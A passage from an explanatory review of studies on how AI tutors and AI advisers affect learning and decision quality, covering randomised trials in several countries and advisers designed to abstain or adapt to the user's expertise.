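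The estimates favour the crutch explanation but don't settle it. When GPT-4 makes no errors on the matching practice problem, the estimated exam loss is 3.5 points, about two-thirds of the average loss of 5.4. But the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so error-free help might have done no harm. Students with the hint-giving version also seem to have done worse on exam problems whose practice versions plain GPT-4 got wrong. Their estimated drop is larger than that of the students who saw those errors, so something else about the problems must be involved.

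Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 doesn't separate the effects of filtering and practice either, because the hint-giving version changed both. It had the right solution, so students didn't need to filter out errors, and it withheld that solution, so they had to practise. The trial needed another group whose AI had the right answers and showed them to students.

### Harm from correct answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI of that kind on American adults. In two online experiments with fractions, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the correct solution to each problem, and participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. A third experiment used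 reading-comprehension questions, five with the AI and three without.

Participants could skip any question, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had given up. These are the results for the last three questions:

| Experiment | Right, control group | Right, after using AI | Skipped, control group | Skipped, after using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
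| Fractions, first | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. This excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more people who were bad at fractions remained in the AI group.

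The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar with some worked solutions, which was removed at the same time as the AI. The loss shrank to 6 points (0.20 standard deviations) but was still statistically significant, while the increase in skipping was not. Since the AI had the correct solutions, participants had almost no wrong answers to filter out, so this is much better evidence than the Turkish trial that right answers can harm later performance.

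People may do worse after using AI partly because they are less willing to make an effort once it is taken away, as well as because they missed practice. Answering five reading questions can hardly make an adult a better reader, yet people who had used AI for those five did 13 points worse on the next three. They also skipped more questions, which could explain up to about half of the loss in each experiment if they would have got every skipped question right. This part of the effect might be smaller in a real exam, where giving up has consequences.

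At the end of the second experiment, people with access to the AI reported how they had used it:

| Main use of the AI | Share of group | Right on the last three | Change since the pretest | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | −11 points | 13% |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | +5 points | 5% |
| Did not use it | 12% | 89% | +11 points | 7% |
| Control group | | 77% | +1 point | 7% |

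The harm seems to be concentrated among people who asked for answers. But people chose how to use the AI, which makes the groups hard to compare. Those who ignored it (third row) practised in much the same way as the control group, yet scored 12 points higher. They were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with, even though the groups had similar scores on the pretest of three easy problems. The same could be true of the 11-point gap between people who wanted hints and people who wanted answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may not be causal.

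### Homework in a Chinese county

Short experiments can't show what happens when students use AI for months. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary-school students in a county in central China over 30 months. About 80% had started using AI by June 2025. The researchers compared the change in each student's results after they started using AI with the change among students who never used it.

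Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% of the average, and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The losses reached 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the college entrance exam, but only among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier.

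These losses were larger among high achievers, although one would expect the opposite if weak students were the ones who used AI badly. Strömberg and colleagues divided students into thirds by their exam scores in September 2022, when almost none of them had AI. Monthly exam scores fell by 24% in the top third and 16% in the bottom third, so AI narrowed the gap by lowering the best students' scores more. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers compared AI users with non-users from the same third.

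However, the contrast is weaker when each group's loss is compared with its own starting score. Both percentages are shares of the average score for all students. If scores follow a bell curve, the reported figures imply that the top third started at about 116 and the bottom third at about 84, where 100 is the average. The top third's drop of 24 points is then 21% of its starting score, and the bottom third's drop of 16 points is 19%.

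Students' failure to spot wrong AI answers can explain little of this. Strömberg and colleagues cite a test in which two Chinese AI models got around 90% of homework and mock-exam questions right. The losses were also concentrated among students who seemed to be having AI do their homework. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users were finishing assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than the quickest non-users. They got high marks for homework and very low marks in exams. AI users who still spent as long on homework as non-users got exam scores similar to theirs, and had scored about average in exams before using AI.

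The study is observational, so some of the loss may have other causes. For example, losing interest in school may lead a student both to start using AI and to do worse in exams. The researchers reply that scores almost never fell this far among students who didn't use AI, so loss of interest can't be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it. The study also relies on students' own reports of when they started using AI.

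The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations would take an average student below about 92% of their peers. Averaging across subjects makes the figure look larger, but even in mathematics the loss was 0.84 standard deviations, roughly four times the loss in the Turkish trial. The time saved on homework was only about 5–6% of the students' study week, and Strömberg and colleagues suspect that these students were handing other schoolwork to AI too. The direction of the effect is believable, but a study that assigns AI at random is needed to confirm its size.

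### A course assistant at the University of Maryland

A randomised trial at the University of Maryland also found a loss over a whole term, but with a different pattern. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025 for *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The university had built an assistant on GPT-4o that drew on materials each instructor chose. Instructors could set it to explain things directly or to act as a tutor. The researchers randomly gave it to the classes of 15 of 30 instructors, matching instructors who taught the same or similar courses.

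Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29, which is less certain (p < 0.10). Access also reduced recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes by 0.90 standard deviations among sections of the same course, and the number of days students used the course website by 0.51.

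Unlike in Turkey and China, the AI's effects on homework scores were nil or negative, so students do not seem to have been handing in excellent answers they hadn't worked for. They seem instead to have done less of the course. About 74% of their requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, while 11% were for practice or test preparation and 0.7% for feedback on their own work. Users were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructor fewer questions.

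Lower grades don't necessarily mean these students learned less. Many courses give marks for taking part, so skipping quizzes and discussions can lower a grade directly. There were also only thirty instructors, so if a few of those with the assistant happened to mark more strictly or set fewer online activities, the results would look worse for the AI.

The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among first-generation students, the first in their families to go to college. This is worrying, but first-generation status reflects family background, not baseline performance. Students with the lowest high-school grades generally used the assistant more than others, yet the researchers found little evidence that its effects differed between most other groups. The trial therefore doesn't show that academically weaker students were harmed most, and it didn't test whether wrong answers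 misled anyone.

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, released a study of middle schools with more encouraging results at the same time. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, gave 6,000 pupils access to Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor. Teachers chose the problems, and the tutor helped pupils through them step by step, in writing or aloud. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all.

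The two studies do not really conflict, because the Arizona study was not a randomised trial, and pupils who solved more problems may have been more motivated anyway. If the benefit is real, the teachers' role is a plausible reason. In Arizona, using the AI meant doing a problem that a teacher had assigned, whereas in Maryland students could use it in place of parts of the course.

### Is it better to hold back the answer?

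*One Click Away* provides better evidence, from a randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils in daily remedial mathematics sessions used the exercise website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which the researchers had set to coach them without giving answers. Over a school year, this raised their achievement by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations. The gain is small and similar to the gains from Khan Academy practice, so the exercises may have contributed more than the AI. Still, the trial shows that AI coaching need not harm pupils who are behind.

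Strömberg and colleagues also point to a Harvard physics course in which highly motivated students learned more in less time with a specially designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class. In China, they note, free tutoring tools already existed, but most students chose tools that gave quick answers.

Holding back help can also reduce learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students study textbook material for an exam, with a reward for doing well on it. Some could use an AI tutor throughout, some had to read on their own first, and the rest had no AI. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

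Ordinary chatbots have helped in other experiments too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests, and the benefit was still there a week later. Students in the middle of the range gained most, so AI did not simply narrow or widen the gap between stronger and weaker students. Part of the benefit came from students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. In the Texas self-study experiment, students who learned with ChatGPT also did better on a later test.

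Whether students had to hand in work may explain much of the disagreement. The students who prepared for an exam with an AI tutor, like those in Texas, had no exercises to hand in, so they had little to gain from a finished answer. In Turkey, practice scores counted towards the final grade, and Chinese students had weekly homework to submit. AI may do the most harm when it can complete an assignment that students would learn from by doing themselves. This is a guess from comparing very different studies, and the essay-writing experiment doesn't fit it well, because those students did have something to produce.

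### Materials that a tutor had already checked

A teacher can also remove students' need to filter AI output by giving them checked material instead of a chatbot. Dang and Nguyen, who proposed the idea of the judgement burden, tested this in a first-year economics course at a British university. The course has two halves, microeconomics and macroeconomics, and a single exam with 50 marks for each. In 2024/25, students received AI-generated podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions for the macroeconomics half. A graduate teaching assistant the students knew from tutorials checked everything against the course documents, which took about half an hour a week.

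Nobody had such materials for microeconomics, or for either half the year before. Dang and Nguyen could therefore compare how marks changed in the two halves, with 85 students in each year:

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics, average mark | 34.1 | 34.9 | +0.7 |
| Microeconomics, average mark | 35.9 | 34.3 | −1.6 |
| Macroeconomics, share below 30 marks | 23.5% | 10.6% | −12.9 points |
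| Microeconomics, share below 30 marks | 7.1% | 18.8% | +11.7 points |

The two changes in average marks differ by 2.3 marks, in favour of the checked materials. About three-quarters of this difference comes from the lowest fifth of marks. The estimated gain is 11 marks at the 10th percentile and close to zero from the 30th percentile upwards. Dang and Nguyen predicted this distribution for material that students don't have to check.

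But worsening microeconomics marks account for nearly half of the improvement in the share below 30 and more than half of the improvement in the average. Students may have shifted revision time from the other half to the half with new materials, which would produce this pattern without any overall gain in learning. Students' marks in the two halves became somewhat more closely related, which counts slightly against this explanation, but the researchers don't rule it out.

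As in the startup experiment, the researchers ranked students by their results at the end. They had no measure of how good the students were beforehand, so they can't show that those who started out weaker gained most.

Even if weaker students did benefit from the study guides, checking may not be the reason. The guides contained practice questions with model answers, which might have helped these students no matter who wrote or checked them. To isolate the effect of checking, researchers would have to give some students uncorrected versions of the same guides. In interviews, some students said they could concentrate on learning once they knew that someone they trusted had looked for errors, which suggests that the label mattered to them.

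### Filtering failures and lost practice

In these studies, students most clearly failed to filter out AI errors in the Turkish practice sessions, where they copied wrong answers and scored worse than they would have with a textbook. There is only weak evidence that those errors also lowered their exam results. The results from the checked economics materials are consistent with the idea that weaker students benefit when someone else filters out the errors, but an ordinary benefit from extra study material would explain them equally well.

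The fraction experiments are the best evidence that students can lose out through missed practice, reduced effort or both, even when there is no bad advice to filter out. The Chinese results are similar and on a much larger scale, but the study design is weaker. In the Maryland trial, students withdrew from a course, which is closer to lost practice than to poor filtering. None of these studies shows that lost practice does more harm to students with lower baseline performance, and in China those students lost less in absolute terms.

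More accurate AI should reduce the first problem by leaving fewer wrong answers to copy, but it could worsen the second by making copying more rewarding. The Chinese data do not show this so far. Students who reached five months of AI use in early 2023 had lost about 25% on their monthly exams, compared with about 16% for those who reached that point in June 2025, even though the tools had improved greatly in between. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers may be adapting.

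## Advisers that decide when to speak

The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial withheld the full solution from every student. The support assistant at the US software firm made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic, but it treated new and experienced agents alike. An adviser could instead adapt to the person it advises. For example, it might contradict a doctor about the kinds of patient that doctor tends to misjudge, and otherwise give no advice. Researchers call an AI adviser's choice not to advise on a case "abstention".

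### A rule for contradicting an expert

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed an AI adviser to fit one expert. The expert makes an initial decision, sees the AI's advice, then makes a final decision. Each contradiction takes up the expert's time, because they have to stop and reconsider even if they end up ignoring the advice.

The paper's name for such an adviser is REV-AI, short for "reliable and value-maximizing AI", and its working version is TeamRules (TR). TeamRules needs four kinds of information:

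1. **The case.** A model trained on past cases estimates how likely each outcome is, such as the chance that a patient with these test results has heart disease.
2. **The expert's errors.** The expert works through practice cases with known answers, which shows where they tend to go wrong.
3. **The expert's response to advice.** During this practice, the expert says how confident they are and then accepts or rejects advice from an ordinary AI. A second model learns to predict acceptance from the expert's confidence and the AI's. The paper calls this tendency "algorithm discretion behavior" (ADB).
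4. **The cost of reconsidering.** The organisation chooses this number. At 0.1, ten reconsiderations cost as much as one wrong decision.

The software then builds a set of if-then rules, such as "if the patient is over 55 and has chest pain during exercise, predict heart disease" (an invented example). It starts with no rules, so the expert decides everything alone. It tries adding, removing and replacing rules, mostly keeping changes that lower the "total team loss" (TTL) on the practice cases. TTL is the sum of the penalties for wrong final decisions and for reconsidering. A rule that keeps contradicting the expert where the expert is usually right raises TTL, so the software tends to discard it.

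For each new patient, the doctor gives a diagnosis and the software checks whether a rule contradicts it. If one does, the software shows its advice only when the expected loss from showing it is lower than the expected loss from withholding it. It also displays its confidence, which is the share of matching past cases in which the rule was right.

### Adding a cost to the formula

The formula for disagreements needs only one more term to describe this kind of choice. Let c be the cost of making someone reconsider, measured in wrong decisions:

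gain per disagreement = r·g − (1 − r)·b − c

As before, r is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, g is the share of its right advice that the user accepts, and b is the share of its wrong advice that the user accepts. The adviser should speak when the result is above zero.

In the hard task from the first section, r is 0.4. Suppose c is 0.1. The weaker user accepts 80% of all advice, right or wrong, so speaking yields 0.32 − 0.48 − 0.10 = −0.26, and the adviser should stay silent. The stronger user accepts 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong, so speaking yields 0.32 − 0.12 − 0.10 = +0.10, and the adviser should speak. The weaker user avoids a loss, but the stronger user still gains, so the gap between them widens by 0.10 per disagreement, compared with 0.36 if the adviser always spoke.

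TeamRules uses a simpler version. It predicts acceptance from the two confidence levels alone, so on any one case it assumes that the expert is as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice. If a is that likelihood and all errors are equally costly, the rule is to speak when:

a × (2r − 1) > c

Here r is the chance that the advice is right in this case. Suppose two doctors both tell the same patient that there is no heart disease, but TeamRules puts the chance of disease at 80%, so both doctors are probably wrong. One doctor is very sure and has a 15% chance of accepting the advice. The expected benefit is 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, which is less than the cost of 0.1, so the adviser gives no advice. The other doctor is unsure and has a 60% chance of accepting. The expected benefit is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the adviser gives its advice.

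That is efficient, but the confident doctor may mistake the silence for agreement when the software has calculated that an objection isn't worthwhile.

The rule also ignores the evidence in the doctor's opinion when it estimates the chance of disease from the patient's data. Suppose the data suggest a 70% chance of disease, but a doctor who is right about 95% of such patients says there is none. If the doctor's errors are unrelated to the patient data, the chance of disease is about 11%, but TeamRules would still use 70% at this point. The way it chooses rules gives some protection, since it would probably reject a rule that wrongly contradicted this doctor in practice.

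### Results with simulated experts

No published study has yet tested TeamRules on real people. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang simulated the experts' decisions, confidence and responses to advice, using data on heart disease and loan applications and fictional data on staff departures. A typical simulated expert was right 60% of the time on some kinds of case and 95% or 100% of the time on others.

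The researchers compared TeamRules mainly with an ordinary adviser, which they had trained to be as accurate as possible and which advised on every case. In one setting, where the simulated doctor was right 83% of the time and the AI 78%, the ordinary adviser made results worse even when reconsidering a decision took no effort. TeamRules improved results, or at least avoided the losses when reconsidering took a lot of effort. The ordinary adviser also did harm in some settings where the AI was more accurate than the expert, because the expert spent too much effort on contradictory advice that led to few corrections.

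The simulations also show how self-knowledge affects the advice a person gets. One simulated doctor diagnosed 90% of men and 60% of women correctly, but was 97.5% confident about everyone. Only about one patient in twelve was a woman, yet 65% of the
 cases in which TeamRules contradicted the doctor involved women. Its advice about women was also more accurate and more confident than the ordinary adviser's, and the doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept it. A second simulated doctor was just as accurate but only about 60% confident about women. TeamRules gave this doctor more advice. As in the experiment with photographs of faces, the AI improved results more when the person knew their own weakness.

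An adviser can add value without reducing the number of errors. In another simulation, the researchers weighted a missed case of heart disease three times as heavily as a false alarm. TeamRules corrected 71% of the doctor's missed diagnoses among younger patients, compared with 49% for the ordinary adviser, but it also caused so many false alarms that the doctor made 18% more errors in total.

These simulations favoured TeamRules because the simulated experts accepted or rejected advice according to the same two confidence levels that TeamRules uses to predict acceptance. The formula for their behaviour came from earlier research on real people, but Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang chose its settings. Wording, tiredness or the AI's last mistake might also affect whether real doctors accept advice. When the researchers deliberately made the acceptance model less accurate, TeamRules added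 less value and in some cases did harm. A trial run on practice cases caught the harmful versions before use, so this check would be essential with real experts.

### Testing silence on real people

TeamRules handles each case separately, on the assumption that silence about one patient won't change how the doctor treats advice about the next. Two of its designers later worked on an experiment that casts doubt on this. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) recruited 600 US adults online and analysed data from the 455 who passed checks on attention and understanding. They recruited extra people with either a lot of financial experience or very little.

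Each participant made eight personal-finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. They chose an option, read an AI adviser's recommendation and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they had been right. Every problem had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. The advice, which the researchers had prepared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, always favoured a good option, but because there were two, the AI could still disagree with someone who was already right.

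The AI advised 213 participants on all eight decisions and the other 242 on only six. On two of decisions three through six, the second group saw only the words "No advice available." The researchers had told this group that the AI would give advice only when it was highly valuable, but chose at random which decisions went without it. This kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups, so any difference in acceptance would come from how people reacted to a selective adviser.

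On the last two decisions, everyone got advice to choose a good option other than their own. The table shows how often people switched to that option and how burdensome they later rated the advice, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Self-rated experts" are the 115 people who most strongly agreed with statements such as "I know how to make complex financial decisions".

| | AI always advised | AI was sometimes silent |
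|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts: accepted advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else: accepted advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Self-rated experts: burden | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Everyone else: burden | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Having the adviser sometimes stay silent raised acceptance of its advice by 15 percentage points among self-rated experts and lowered it by 5 among everyone else. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the 5-point fall could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger when the researchers counted only the most confident people as experts, and it was no longer significant when they included less confident people.

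The selective adviser's silence seems to have preserved self-rated experts' willingness to take advice more than it increased it. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance started at about the same level, 57% with the constant adviser and 61% with the selective one. Acceptance later fell to 41% with the constant adviser and rose slightly to 67% with the selective one. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 182 decisions, but they don't support the simple explanation that the selective adviser's flattering description made people trust it from the start.

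### Is advice tiring?

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues think that constant advice wears confident people out. Someone with a firm opinion has to weigh it against the AI's every time the two differ, and may eventually stop bothering. They cite a study of radiologists in which two of three hospital departments found this so demanding that they stopped using the AI's input. An adviser that stays silent spares confident people this effort, but leaves people who find the decision itself difficult without help.

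People who are responsible for an AI's output may have a similar preference. In *AdvisorX* (2025), university staff reviewed a chatbot's draft replies to students. When the chatbot lacked the information it needed, they preferred it to state this and stop. They found hedging words such as "may" unhelpful or misleading.

To test the explanation, the researchers asked participants at the end whether, for instance, understanding the AI had been mentally demanding. As the table shows, silence reduced the burden only for self-rated experts. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They combined this reduction with the link between burden and acceptance, and estimated that the lower burden raised self-rated experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2).

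So burden explains only about a seventh of the 15-point rise among self-rated experts, and the rest remains unexplained. The paper still concludes that burden accounts for the effect, partly because almost no effect seemed to remain after the analysis adjusted for burden. But the analysis estimated a single remaining effect for everyone. Silence moved the two groups in opposite directions, so their average would be close to zero whatever the cause.

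The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Participants rated the burden after making all their decisions, so people who had accepted the advice may have remembered it as less trouble.

The comparison may also have made constant advice look worse than it usually is. On the two decisions where the selective adviser was silent, the constant adviser recommended "the other" good option, even to people who had already chosen a good one. Participants with the constant adviser therefore had about three disagreements with it in the first six decisions, compared with one for the other group. Being told to swap one good answer for another might annoy people who know the subject. The researchers found no sign that self-rated experts who had more disagreements later accepted less advice, but this check covered only 55 people and could have missed a real effect.

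### One rule, opposite effects

Self-rated expertise was a poor guide to skill in this experiment. Across all eight decisions, self-rated experts' first answers were right about 73% of the time, compared with about 70% for everyone else. People's actual accuracy made no detectable difference to how they reacted to silence. The result is therefore about users' confidence, and it doesn't show that silence suits strong performers.

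Acceptance also matters less than getting the right answer in the end. The paper's appendix gives the share of final answers that were right:

| | AI always advised | AI was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, decisions 3–6 | 85% | 82% |
| Self-rated experts, decisions 7–8 | 78% | 87% |
| Everyone else, decisions 3–6 | 93% | 84% |
| Everyone else, decisions 7–8 | 90% | 85% |

During decisions 3 to 6, the adviser's silence lowered the less confident group's performance by 9 points, because they had been following good advice and now got it only half the time. Over the last six decisions, self-rated experts did about 1 point better with the selective adviser and everyone else did about 8 points worse. A real system should do better, since it would stay silent when its advice was weak instead of at random, but it would need to choose well to make up for such a loss.

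On the last two decisions, the selective adviser left self-rated experts 9 points more accurate than the constant adviser did, and everyone else 5 points less accurate. This narrowed the gap, because the self-rated experts had been 12 points behind with the constant adviser and were 2 points ahead with the selective one. In many workplaces, though, confident people are the better performers. If confident staff were right 85% of the time with a constant adviser and unconfident staff 75%, a selective adviser with the same effects would change those figures to 94% and 70%, and the gap would grow from 10 points to 24. A single rule for when to speak can therefore widen a gap even if all the advice is correct and nobody fails to filter it.

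A firm that measured only the average effect of silence could easily miss this, because the rise in acceptance among self-rated experts and the fall among everyone else almost exactly cancel out across the whole sample. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for different kinds of user and giving constant advice to those who depend on it. They did not test an adviser that adjusts to the user in this way.

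### Adjusting to how people use advice

Other researchers have tested advisers that adapt to real users, but these advisers usually adapt to how much people rely on the AI, not to how skilled people are. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), participants played a doctor treating aliens during a 20-minute shift. Each alien was a logic puzzle with its own symptoms and treatment rules. The AI could show its answer before the participant chose a medicine, show it afterwards, or give no answer.

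To find out who relied on the AI too much, the researchers included questions on which they had the AI give a wrong answer. Two well-chosen questions of this kind were enough to predict, with over 90% accuracy, whether someone would be in the half of participants who overrelied more on later questions, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier study, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), found that people's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout a session but personality questionnaires barely predicted it.

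In a second experiment, the system changed its approach after those two questions. For instance, it was meant to hide the AI's answer from overreliant people when the AI was uncertain, but still show it to people who checked the AI's answers, because even a wrong suggestion might help them work out the right one. Overreliant people were more accurate with this system than with systems that didn't adapt in this way, and the others were about as accurate with either. Since people who overrely less tend to be more accurate on this kind of task, an adviser like this should narrow the gap.

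The help people had received earlier also affected how they used the AI later. Those who had always seen its answer first seemed to develop different habits from those who had seen a mixture of types of help. An adviser that adapts to its users' behaviour therefore also partly shapes that behaviour. Another example could be that self-rated experts became less likely to accept financial advice when it was constant.

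A person's trust can also change from one question to the next. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used science questions and medical diagnoses to test help that varied with the user's current level of trust. The AI was right about two-thirds of the time, so always trusting it or always distrusting it would lead to many mistakes. Adapting the help improved the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 20%, and making people pause before they decided reduced overreliance. Everyone still gets the advice with a forced pause, which may suit users who would feel they had lost help if the AI gave none.

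### One rule for the average user

Learning when advice helps people in general is much easier than learning when it helps a particular person. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026), some people judge each case with extra information, such as an AI's prediction, and others judge it without. Software then learns to predict how much the information reduces errors on each kind of case. If people get 30% of similar cases wrong without the information and 18% wrong with it, the information's value is 12 percentage points. The system shows the information on the cases where this value is highest, up to a set limit, and never where it predicts the information would increase errors.

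Because each person needs to judge a case only once, this approach avoids the long individual practice that TeamRules requires. But the value of showing a prediction is an average over users. Suppose a prediction cuts weaker users' errors by 20 points and raises stronger users' errors by 10. If the two groups are the same size, errors fall by 5 points on average, so the system may show the prediction to everyone and harm the stronger users. If the effects on the two groups were swapped, it would harm the weaker users.

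Giacchetta and colleagues ran two studies in which either the software or the participants chose when to show the AI's prediction. When the software chose, participants made better decisions on one task and about equally good ones on the other. A further analysis suggests that people may follow advice less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it. If so, advice shown at exactly the right moment could still help less because the user didn't ask for it.

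A more drastic approach is to stop showing the AI's answer to the person making the decision. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares ordinary advice with a system in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides whenever they disagree. Suppose everyone involved, including the AI, is right 70% of the time and makes mistakes independently. By the paper's formulas, a person who accepts 80% of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong, stays at 70%. With the second person, accuracy rises to about 78%. Someone who accepts 80% of the right advice and only 20% of the wrong reaches about 83% with ordinary advice, so switching to the other system would lower accuracy. The system helps people who can't tell good advice from bad without requiring them to learn how, but in this example the second person has to decide 42% of cases.

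## What a chatbot would need to know about its user

TeamRules learns where an expert goes wrong from practice cases with known answers. A general chatbot rarely has similar data. When someone asks it how to raise sales, it seldom gets information on what they did next or whether it worked. Often it has only the conversation, which may reveal very little. In Kenya, a classifier given the owners' questions could not tell weaker owners from stronger ones.

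It is also unclear what the chatbot should estimate about its user. Most research has focused on estimating how much a user knows about a topic. For advice, it matters more whether the user can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. This ability often goes with knowledge but isn't the same. Baseline performance differs from both, since a shop can do badly because of its location even if its owner judges advice well.

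### Four possible clues

A chatbot could start by asking what the user would do without it. The answer shows what the user thinks before the chatbot influences them, and whether the two disagree. But if the question is open-ended, nobody can mark the answer right or wrong. A shop owner who plans to cut prices may be copying the shop next door or may have just found a cheaper supplier. Asking first also delays help, and in Fischer, Rau and Rilke's experiment, students who had to read alone before using an AI tutor learned less than those who could use it throughout.

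The user could also state how confident they are. This may help predict whether they will accept advice, but it is a poor guide to whether they should. In the experiment on financial advice, self-rated experts were hardly more accurate than everyone else.

Self-ratings did no better in *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2025), a study of 515 conversations between shoppers and an AI assistant. Participants had to find the camera, laptop or other product that best fitted a short story. Self-described experts succeeded 36% of the time and self-described novices 44%. When the researchers instead grouped people by a test of product knowledge, experts succeeded 40% of the time and novices 36%. The researchers see this reversal as strong evidence that overconfidence hides incompetence, but with groups of this size, both gaps could easily be due to chance. The weak correlation between self-ratings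 and test scores is a better reason to distrust self-ratings.

Facts about the user's situation, such as profit margins and savings, can reduce how much judgement the user needs, even though they don't measure that judgement. If they make the chatbot's suggestions suit the business better on average, even an owner who picks among them at random will gain. The evidence for this is indirect. The Chinese e-commerce tool that chose training materials for new sellers used data on each seller's performance, but no trial has isolated the effect of using those data.

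The fourth clue is what happened after earlier advice. A chatbot with a memory could ask a week later whether sales had risen, but one shop's results are very noisy. Suppose weekly profit typically varies by 30% for reasons unrelated to the advice. To distinguish a 10% improvement clearly from chance (at twice its standard error), the owner would have to compare about 72 weeks before the change with 72 weeks after it. The support assistant at the US software firm avoided this problem by learning from a very large number of chats. A chatbot could pool results across shops too, but advice that works for one shop may not suit another.

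### Inferring expertise from what people write

Chatbots already pitch their answers at some level of expertise, often one too high for the user. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, analysed 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. The replies were pitched above the user's apparent expertise in 57% of conversations and below it in 4%. An automated classifier produced these ratings, so the figures depend on how well it can infer expertise from text.

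Language models were bad at judging users' expertise in the shopping study. Kostric and colleagues gave two models whole conversations and asked them to label each shopper a novice, an intermediate or an expert. The models were right between 21% and 49% of the time, depending on the model and instructions. Models that the researchers trained on labelled conversations reached about 52%. A program that labelled everyone an intermediate would probably have done at least as well as any of these models, because the researchers defined novices as roughly the bottom fifth on the knowledge test and experts as roughly the top fifth, which should make about 60% of people intermediates.

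Experts and novices wrote only slightly differently. Experts mentioned 9.0 specific features, such as disc brakes, per conversation, and novices mentioned 6.8. Experts also said more about what they wanted the product for (5.4 mentions compared with 4.6), so the balance between the two kinds of detail was almost the same in both groups. Newer models may detect such differences better, but they can't recover information that a message doesn't contain.

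A chatbot can learn more about its user by asking questions. In *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026), models had to place users on a five-level scale from novice to expert. Models that asked no questions were right 16–22% of the time, about the same as guessing. Cao and Huang's system, PASSING, asked an average of 1.2 follow-up questions to find out what the user knew and how they reasoned. Its accuracy was 77–87% with simulated users and 56–77% with human participants.

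This contrast makes asking look better than it would be in practice. The queries were exam questions, and the researchers assigned a level to the person asking, so the wording of a query revealed almost nothing about that person. The human participants also played a role, using a list of the concepts that someone at their level should know. Real users' knowledge is patchier, and some will exaggerate it. Still, the result shows that a short question can reveal something that the original query doesn't, although questions that were too hard tended to frustrate users.

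The way people type is another clue to their expertise. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had 40 students send a chatbot 1,270 queries about chemistry, computer science and business, and rate their own expertise on each query from 1 to 5. Students who rated themselves expert typed technical terms faster and more evenly. A system that used both the text and the typing predicted the ratings with an average error of 0.40 points, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method.

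That earlier method is very easy to beat. Just over half of the queries came from self-rated novices, so always guessing "novice" would have been off by only about 0.95 points. The new system also had ten of the same user's earlier queries and the user's ratings of them, and it did worse when its examples came from other people. Typing added little, since the error was 0.49 without it.

In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated their satisfaction with different answers to their own queries. They gave standard answers 3.59 out of 5, answers fitted to the system's guess of their level 3.98, and answers fitted to their self-rating 4.01. People evidently like answers that match the level they think they are at. The ratings don't show whether such answers helped them make better decisions.

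### When a guess makes the answer worse

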